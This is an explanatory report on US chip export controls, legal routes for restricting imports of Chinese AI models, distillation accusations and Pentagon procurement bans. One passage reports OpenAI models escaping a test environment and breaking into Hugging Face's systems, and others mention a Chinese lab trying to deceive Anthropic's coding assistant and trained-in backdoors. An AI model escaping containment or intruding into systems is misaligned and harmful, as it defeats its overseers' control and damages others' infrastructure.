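# Restricting Exports to Foreign AI Developers While Importing Their Models: Risks, Purchasing Rules and Testing

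## What is restricted on the way out and how foreign models come in

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful computer chips from Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI). It has done much less to restrict imports of Chinese models, and American companies and citizens may download, run, alter and build products on most of the models that Chinese developers publish. This is an asymmetric regime, meaning trade rules that restrict what a foreign AI developer may receive but not the entry of the models and services it makes.

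Chips matter because developers need them to train models. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the model processes huge amounts of text, and software adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and the American company Nvidia designs the ones that most developers want. Chips are physical goods from a handful of factories, so customs officers can stop them, but the finished weights are a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate.

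### Three forms of import

A foreign model can arrive as a download. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained weights for anyone to copy. The user then runs the model on their own machine or on rented servers, without the developer's involvement. Prompts stay with whoever operates that machine, since the weights cannot send data by themselves, although the software around them could. The user can also change the model, for instance by training it further, which produces a derivative model. The developer cannot alter or take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. That protects the user against later tampering, but a flaw in the copy stays there until the user deals with it.

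With a hosted service, by contrast, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and people reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer receives every prompt and attached document, and can replace the model overnight without telling anyone. The customer never holds the weights, so cannot examine them.

In the third form, which is harder to see from outside, an American company builds a coding assistant or a customer-service agent with a foreign model inside and sells it under its own name. If the company downloaded the weights, the model runs on its own servers or its cloud provider's, customer data stays there, and the company decides when the model changes. If the product passes requests to the foreign developer's API, that developer receives the data and controls the model. The product looks the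 same to customers either way, so they learn what is inside only if the vendor tells them or somebody works it out.

How a foreign model is supplied affects what a test can establish. A laboratory that tests downloaded weights tests the exact file that others will run, but its results for a hosted service apply only to the version on the server that day. The model inside a product may be a derivative that only the vendor has examined.

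### The chip controls and their reversals

The first broad chip rule, dated October 7, 2022, controlled advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, and included measures on supercomputers and chipmaking (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, tightened the rules a year later. When it announced a revision of that update, it described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim more broadly, as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can put into leading models for civilian as well as military purposes. Under either description, the controls do not address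 whether a Chinese model is safe for an American to use.

A control of this kind usually requires the exporter to apply for a licence rather than banning the export outright. The bureau announces in advance how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. Much of the argument in 2025 and 2026 was over which chips each policy should cover.

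The controls use measured performance thresholds, so a manufacturer can design a chip to fall just below them. Nvidia did so with the H20, which it made for the Chinese market after the 2023 update. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, and sales stopped. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to let sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue.

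The larger reversal concerned the H200, a much stronger chip. President Trump announced in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally moved the H200 and its equivalents, along with weaker chips, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must also test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. The export rules contain no comparable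 check on foreign models entering the United States.

Beijing also restricted imports of the chips that Washington had approved for export. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, James reported, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and collected a 25% tariff as the Taiwanese-made chips passed through the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October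 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Renting chips abroad: the November 2026 rule

The rules so far governed where chips went and who received them. Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued on May 31 confirmed that advanced chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence even when they go to another country. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, in Malaysia for example, and send its training job over the internet. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to such remote access, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Lawler's bill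 to change this has passed the House.

The administration then closed the gap by regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, which binds at once while the bureau collects comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. The bureau did not draft it alone: its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is simply the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

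Under the new control, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (990 × 16), and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same score, so the rule covers a training run of that size but allows small jobs. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by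 splitting the work between sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one.

A data centre that starts to serve Chinese customers on this scale after buying its chips also needs a licence. One that was already doing so before the rule came out has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will review applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Exporters and data-centre operators are responsible for meeting these requirements and must find out who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster also describe some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals as contestable.

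The same document requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will leak to China. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The document also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. The repeal removes the only category in American export law for AI model weights, which covered exports of weights but not imports.

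The rule can affect foreign models offered as hosted services, because it is meant to cover running advanced models as well as training them, and a hosted service needs chips for every answer. If a Chinese developer serves American or European customers from rented American chips in Singapore and uses more than the threshold, the data centre's operator now needs a licence. The rule does not apply to downloaded models, because the user supplies the computer.

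### What an Entity List entry forbids

Chip controls apply to a class of goods, whoever the buyer in a given country is, while the Entity List applies to named parties. It is the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom exports need a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

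Zhipu, a Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 16, 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) names Zhipu and nine related companies, on the ground that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Exporters need a licence to send them anything "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), and applications face a presumption of denial. The phrase covers American goods in general, from advanced chips to ordinary office computers, as well as unpublished software and technical data and some foreign products that depend on American technology. Zhipu's entry is among the strictest. For some listed parties, exporters need a licence only for certain items, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025).

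These restrictions apply to sending items to Zhipu. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that an Entity List entry does not prohibit buying from the listed company. It warns, however, that goods of American origin may have reached the seller without the proper licence, and asks buyers to check. It also treats any dealing with a listed party as a "red flag" and advises caution. The Bureau has no jurisdiction over imports, so it could not stop a shipment at the border. Other agencies' sanctions may apply to a particular company, but an Entity List entry does not trigger them.

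So an American can download Zhipu's weights without breaking any export rule. Using Zhipu's hosted service is riskier, and companies could easily overlook the risk. Unlike a download, an API call sends Zhipu the user's prompt. If that prompt contains unpublished source code or engineering data that falls under the regulations, sending it could count as an export to a listed party.

The list also covers only the companies it names. In September 2025 the bureau published a rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a Zhipu affiliate that is not on the list can receive many ordinary American goods that Zhipu cannot. For advanced chips, however, the licence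 requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

People with a stake in the export controls disagree about whether they work. When the remote-access rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in AI. The day before Zhipu's listing took effect, the company said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. But a company with customers to reassure would say that whether or not it was true. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips,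 not money. Companies' actions are better evidence than their announcements, and Chinese companies have paid to rent American chips abroad and bought H200s when they could, which they would hardly do if the shortage did not hurt them. However, James describes Chinese-made chips as having cornered the home market by the time the H200s arrived, and Beijing has been willing to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in storage to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. The controls may well have hastened that shift. They seem to raise Chinese developers' costs, but nobody can say with confidence how many months of delay they cause, because the rules have changed repeatedly, developers got round them for years by renting chips, and there is no way to observe how China would have done without them.

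### One model from chips to product

Z.ai released its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025. The weights carry the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. Suppose an American software company wants to build a coding assistant on the model.

Most of the law applies at the beginning, to the chips. If Z.ai used advanced American chips, the rule depends on when and how it got them. Before October 2022 it could buy them freely. After that, exporters needed a licence for the controlled types, and since January 2025 they have needed one to send Z.ai any American product. The relaxed rules for the H200 do not help Z.ai, because the exporter must certify that no restriction on the buyer forbids the sale. If Z.ai rented chips abroad for GLM-4.5, the older, disputed rules would apply. If it rents more than the threshold for a successor today, the data centre needs a licence.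 If it trained on Chinese-made chips, American law applies only indirectly, through the limits on chipmaking equipment and on factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

American export controls limit what goes into a training run, but the training itself requires no American permission. Nor does any American export rule govern a Chinese company such as Z.ai when it puts its own model files online for free.

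The American company then downloads the weights from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. The Bureau of Industry and Security has no say over the import, and the Entity List does not forbid the company to take what Z.ai offers. The company pays Z.ai nothing and sends it nothing, so the bureau's "red flag" leaves a compliance officer with little to investigate. (The Commerce Department does have a separate power to block technology transactions with foreign adversaries, which is not an export control.)

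Next the company trains Z.ai's model further on its own code and installs the result in a data centre in Ohio, on H200s or something newer. It needs no licence for those chips, which Z.ai itself is not allowed to buy. The company can sell the assistant to private customers without asking the bureau, though government customers have their own purchasing rules. If it had connected the assistant to Z.ai's API instead, it would have had to ask what technical data Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, would receive in customers' prompts. The export regulations don't require the model to be tested at any stage, so the company decides whether anyone examines it before customers start to use it.

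## What United States law can do about imported models

As of December 2026, no general rule forbids Americans from importing foreign AI models. The broadest powers that might support such a rule come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use the act to regulate or prohibit Americans' dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The act is the legal basis for economic sanctions and for the ICTS rules, which let the Commerce Department block transactions in information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. But the act has an exception for information, and it is unsettled whether model weights fall under it.

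### The exemption for information

The exception, known as the Berman amendment, stops the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Howard Berman, a California congressman, sponsored it in 1988, after customs officers had been seizing books and magazines from embargoed countries. The text on CustomsMobile, a trade law website, covers commercial and non-commercial exchanges, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, films, photographs, CD ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. The exemption excludes certain controlled exports but has no matching exclusion for imports.

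Courts applied the exemption in 2020. That August, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to ban dealings with the Chinese owners of the video app TikTok and the messaging app WeChat. In September the department told app stores to stop distributing both. Judge Carl Nichols, a federal district judge in Washington, blocked the TikTok download ban hours before it was due to start. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, not videos. Nichols replied that TikTok's users exchange films, photographs and news across borders, that the ban would cut them off, and that the act also rules out indirect regulation. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania reached the same conclusion in a suit by three people who earned money from their TikTok videos. Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on a different ground, finding that it raised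 serious free-speech questions because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app. President Biden revoked Trump's orders on both apps in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the merits.

These decisions only partly help an importer of weights. Nichols and Beetlestone protected what people posted on TikTok, but did not decide whether the app's own code was informational. With an open-weight model, the dispute would be about the file itself. The importer could point out that the file is a list of numbers that the developer has published for everyone, often with a scientific paper, and that the exemption applies regardless of format. The government could answer that weights are more like machinery than books or films, because people run a model to get work done. The Commerce Department evidently believes that some software falls outside the exemption, since it used the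 ICTS rules in 2024 to ban the antivirus products of the Russian company Kaspersky.

The closest precedent on software concerns exports. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had marketed a chemistry program to Iranian companies. The court accepted the Treasury's view that the exemption covers only works that are already complete, not those the seller will make or adapt for the customer. On that reasoning, the exemption is more likely to cover a finished weights file than a hosted service, which generates a new answer to each request.

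### Why customs law does not stop a download

Another route is section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets the US International Trade Commission exclude imported "articles" that infringe American patents or involve unfair competition. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), however, an appeals court ruled that digital files are not articles, because the statute uses the word to mean material things. ClearCorrect made clear plastic braces in Houston. Its staff in Pakistan created digital models of the positions through which a patient's teeth would move and sent the files to Texas, where the company 3D-printed the models and shaped the braces on them. A competitor, Align Technology, complained that this infringed its patents, and the commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files. The court overturned the order by two votes to one. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Congress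 had meant the law to keep up with new forms of trade.

Under the decision, the commission cannot exclude downloaded weights, even if the developer built the model on stolen trade secrets. It could still exclude a robot or laptop with the same weights installed, because those are material things.

Whether weights are information, a good or a service depends on the statute and on how the model arrives. A download isn't a good under section 337 and may be information under IEEPA. A hosted model looks like a service, though the Commerce Department has also treated access to one as an export. On June 12, 2026, the department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic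 could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. The government could argue that if remote access to an American model is an export, remote access to a Chinese model is an import, but it would still need a statute that restricts such imports.

### The ICTS rules, step by step

The information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules do not depend on the word "articles". They implement a May 2019 executive order in which President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' technology. The Commerce Department issued interim procedures in January 2021 and published the final ones in the Federal Register as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024). Suppose a company in Ohio downloads Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

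The department would first check whether the rules cover the developer. China is on the Commerce Secretary's list of foreign adversaries, and a 2024 revision added Macau to its entry. Having its headquarters in China is enough to bring Moonshot under the rules, so officials would not have to prove that Beijing directs it. In the government's online text of the regulations (eCFR), *§ 791.2 Definitions* also covers companies elsewhere that Chinese owners control. It covers Chinese citizens living abroad too, unless they are American citizens or permanent residents, so the rules could apply to a model that a Chinese researcher publishes from London.

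The model must also be a covered technology. The definition covers any hardware, software or service whose main purpose is to process, store, retrieve or communicate information electronically. The scope provision in force before the 2024 revision, which PocketLaw reproduces, adds technology "integral to" artificial intelligence and machine learning. The summary in *15 CFR part 7*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, also describes AI software as covered.

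There must also be a transaction, which means any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of the technology. Importation includes bringing it in "via electronic transmission", and "dealing in" includes receiving it. None of these definitions requires payment. The Ohio company therefore imports Kimi K3 when it downloads the file, and enters into further transactions when it installs and uses it. Intermediaries also count as parties, and Hugging Face could be one.

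The company would have a stronger argument against IEEPA's next condition, that a foreign country or national has "any interest" in the property. Moonshot keeps an interest in its hosted service, but its interest in a published copy of the weights is weaker, because it cannot take the file back. The government would reply that Moonshot still licenses the copy and that courts read "interest" broadly. However, it is doubtful that copyright protects weights, since software produces them during training.

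In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court in New Orleans considered sanctions that the Treasury had imposed on Tornado Cash, a service that used self-executing programs to conceal cryptocurrency payments. The court held that the programs nobody could alter or stop others from using were not property that the Treasury could block. Open weights are similar because nobody can withdraw a copy that others hold. But a developer can attach licence terms to them, and Chinese developers have begun to do so. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms make it easier to argue that the developer keeps an interest in the model.

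The rules are unclear about derivative models. They cover technology that an adversary's companies "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied", but the definitions do not say how much of a product those companies must have contributed. Suppose the Ohio company retrains Kimi K3 and sells the result under its own name. Commerce could claim authority over the product because Moonshot designed and trained the base model, or it could decide that enough American work had gone into the product to put it outside the rules.

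Finally, Commerce must find an unacceptable risk. The executive order describes three kinds: sabotage or subversion of technology in the United States, catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, and any other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety. The last is broad enough to cover almost any serious concern. The factors for this finding, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, include threat assessments from the Director of National Intelligence and orders by other agencies to remove a product. Commerce may consider test results, but it does not have to test the product before acting.

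The Commerce Department can start a review itself or at another agency's request. If it finds a risk that warrants action, it consults other agencies and issues an initial determination that proposes to prohibit the transaction or allow it on conditions. The parties can dispute the findings or propose remedies, such as running the model on isolated servers. The department then seeks agreement among the agencies, makes a final determination and publishes any prohibition. Violators face civil or criminal penalties. An order can cover a whole class of transactions. For open weights, this would be the only practical kind of order, since thousands of people may hold copies.

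The Berman amendment still limits Commerce's rules, because their authority comes from IEEPA, the act it amended. The text of the rules clearly covers free downloads, but a court might still hold that the act forbids applying the rules to them.

### Connected vehicles as a precedent

Commerce might act against a whole type of product rather than a named company, as it did in its January 2025 ICTS rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that communicate with the outside world by mobile network, satellite or similar link. The department feared that China or Russia could use those systems to collect data about Americans or to interfere with cars remotely. Starting with model year 2027, the rule prohibits the sale of new passenger cars whose communication or automated-driving software comes from companies with a sufficient link to either country. The ban extends to communication hardware from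 model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must file declarations that they comply and keep the supporting records. In July 2026, connected vehicles were the only product class with its own subpart in eCFR's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*.

Commerce could copy the basic method for AI. It could define a class of covered models, allow time to replace them, and require companies to certify where their models came from. Enforcement would be much harder than for cars because anyone can copy and rename a set of weights, and an American who has modified a derivative model may not know its full ancestry. Cars come from a limited number of manufacturers that already keep records of their suppliers, and each car has a model year and an identification number.

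The vehicle rule also exempts open-source software if its complete human-readable source code is available to everyone and nobody has modified it for proprietary use without sharing the changes. Open-weight models do not fit this exemption well, because weights are not human-readable and most developers withhold their training data and code. In a rule on AI models, Commerce would have to decide whether to write a similar exemption for weights. The exemption would cover most Chinese open-weight models, but without it the rule would apply to the ones that researchers and small companies use most.

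### What the Constitution would allow

Congress could avoid the Berman amendment by passing a new statute, because the amendment limits only the president's use of IEEPA. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI technology. Congress had already passed a law of this kind for TikTok in April 2024. It required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business, and barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app until ByteDance did so.

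The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government argued that the law would prevent China from collecting data on some 170 million American users and from secretly manipulating what they saw. The Court relied on the data collection interest and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. It deferred to the government's judgment about future threats and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

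That reasoning would support restrictions on a Chinese chatbot app, whose operator receives everything people type. It would be a much weaker basis for restricting downloaded weights, which cannot send data to the developer by themselves. The government would need another reason, such as that a model writes insecure code or might contain a backdoor (a behaviour deliberately trained into it that appears only after a particular trigger). Courts would probably defer considerably to such a claim, but they would still ask whether the evidence applied to every banned model and whether a narrower rule, such as one for power grids and hospitals, would be enough.

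The government would first argue that weights are not speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, since nobody can read them as they would a program. Whether a model's answers are speech is a separate question. In 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at an early stage of a case that a chatbot's output is speech.

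Foreign developers abroad have no First Amendment rights, but American users could assert their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court held that Americans are entitled to receive foreign political publications. The post office had been holding back what it called communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. A ban on Chinese models because they repeat Beijing's views on Taiwan would therefore be much more vulnerable to legal challenge than one based on security flaws. Politicians who give both reasons in public would make a ban harder to defend.

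### What the administration considered

The Trump administration considered several of these powers but used none of them against Chinese models. The fullest account came from Axios in July 2026. According to a summary of it, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025. It also circulated draft rules that would have used supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Officials discussed an executive order requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any later compromise. Two security offices considered public warnings to businesses. These plans stalled because other officials feared they would hurt innovation.

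*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with China. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which independent evaluators ranked close to the best American models. Axios reported that several opponents of stricter controls had left the administration by then, and that officials now preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually by using government purchasing, threatening to list companies and publicizing security flaws. One source called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

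Industry was divided over restricting open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios's sources said that those laboratories or their allies had proposed restrictions every few months. That history gives the courts and the public a reason to ask for evidence from people who do not sell a competing product, though it does not show that the security concerns are false.

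### Would an Entity List entry block American use?

A listing restricts only what others may send to the company, so the export rules do not support the claim, also made in the summary of the Axios report, that a listing would "effectively block American access to their technology without a government license". Lawfare's statement that a listing would put licence restrictions on Moonshot's "imports" is correct only if "imports" means the American goods that Moonshot buys.

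The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict only items "subject to the EAR", and its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes most published software from that category. An American company that modifies a listed developer's model and posts the new weights online for everyone would generally not need a licence, even though the developer could download them.

Z.ai has been on the list for nearly two years, but its weights remain available and American companies use them openly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. To investigate the breach, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Uren reported that the leading American models' safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. So, eighteen months after Z.ai was listed, Hugging Face ran the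 company's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

A listing could still discourage use. Cautious legal departments may avoid any connection with a listed company, and investors or insurers may object. A customer that needs technical support could break the rules by sending the developer unpublished code. If the developer loses access to American chips, its later models may be worse. Together, these effects could cause a real loss of business for Chinese developers, but they depend on companies' choices rather than a ban on downloading.

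Treasury sanctions would go further. Full blocking sanctions prohibit Americans from dealing in any property in which the target has an interest, so they would stop subscriptions, payments and negotiated licences. They are less certain to stop free downloads, for the same reasons that the ICTS rules are uncertain. The Berman amendment also applies to sanctions under IEEPA, and a court would have to decide whether the developer still has an interest in a copy it has given away.

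### Does distillation justify an import ban?

Bessent proposed sanctions over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The White House had accused China in April 2026 of "industrial-scale campaigns" against American laboratories, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI set out the accusation in detail.

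*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It says the Chinese government was "likely" aware. The companies reportedly sent requests through cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among developers. MiniMax reportedly also tried to trick Anthropic's coding assistant into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

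The agencies have access to intelligence and company records that outsiders lack, and their account names specific companies and models, but some of its details are inconsistent. They allege that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 first appeared. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, though it is an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence. These errors and oddities do not refute the main accusation, but a court would want the underlying logs. Researchers also disagree about how much distillation matters. Uren reported that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, although OpenAI is one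 of the alleged victims.

Even if every allegation is true, the government may not be able to keep the resulting models out. The agencies accuse the companies of violating terms of use, which is ordinarily a matter for a contract suit. Copyright offers little help, because American law requires a human author and the copied material is largely a model's output. A trade-secrets claim is more promising. Federal law permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the use of false accounts could support a claim. The owner would still have to show that answers available to any paying customer revealed something secret. The House committee on China called DeepSeek's methods "unlawful" in an earlier report, available from govinfo, but courts do not have to accept the legislators' conclusion.

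If a laboratory proved theft, the remedies would fall mostly on the company that committed it. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit significant theft of American trade secrets. A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider the Commerce blacklist or IEEPA sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Neither the act nor the bill would change the law on downloads. The International Trade Commission can exclude goods made with stolen secrets, but under *ClearCorrect* that power does not extend to model weights. Restrictions under the ICTS rules depend on whether a technology endangers the United States, not on whether its maker copied someone.

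The advisory's three main recommendations are that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information about campaigns. It does not recommend that anyone stop using Chinese models.

### The position in December 2026

By mid-October, the administration had taken no Entity List action over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A month later, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. They were discussing a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear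 whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, though it told Reuters that most of its AI activity relies on American models and that approved American providers run the Chinese ones.

A disclosure requirement would be easier to defend in court than a ban, because nobody would lose access to a model and the Supreme Court has been fairly lenient since 1985 towards laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell. Compliance might still be difficult for a company that buys software from a vendor and doesn't know which models it contains.

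On November 20 the two House committees published their joint findings, with non-binding recommendations under headings such as "Know What Is Running" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The Commerce Department could open an ICTS review of a Chinese model without waiting for Congress, but an order against free downloads would almost certainly be challenged in court under the Berman amendment, over which the government lost two cases in 2020.

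## Government purchasing rules and device bans

Governments have more freedom when they are the customer. An agency can refuse a product without declaring an emergency, and nobody outside government loses access to it, so the Berman amendment and the First Amendment present few obstacles. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to stop using the models of one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. It had passed no equivalent law for civilian agencies. In July 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, described a federal procurement ban on Chinese models as a step the administration could consider, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot reposted.

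### The Pentagon's DeepSeek ban

The ban is in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* defines this as any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. It also covers AI from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%.

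Section 1532 bans DeepSeek's models regardless of how they are delivered, whether through the phone app or as a copy downloaded to an isolated Pentagon machine. The ban does not depend on a test, and the section contains no procedure for DeepSeek to get a model readmitted by showing that it is safe.

For other Chinese developers, the Secretary had to "consider", within the same 30 days, issuing guidance to remove AI made by a "covered artificial intelligence company" that the Secretary determines to be a national security risk. A company is covered if it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if one of those countries has unmitigated ownership, control or influence over it. It is also covered if it appears on the government's Consolidated Screening List, which includes the Entity List, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list).

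The lists matter mainly for companies with complicated structures. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, operates from Hangzhou, but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, so its lawyers might dispute where it is domiciled. The Pentagon added Alibaba and the search company Baidu to the 1260H list in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba now falls under the definition regardless of its domicile. It denied having military ties and threatened to sue.

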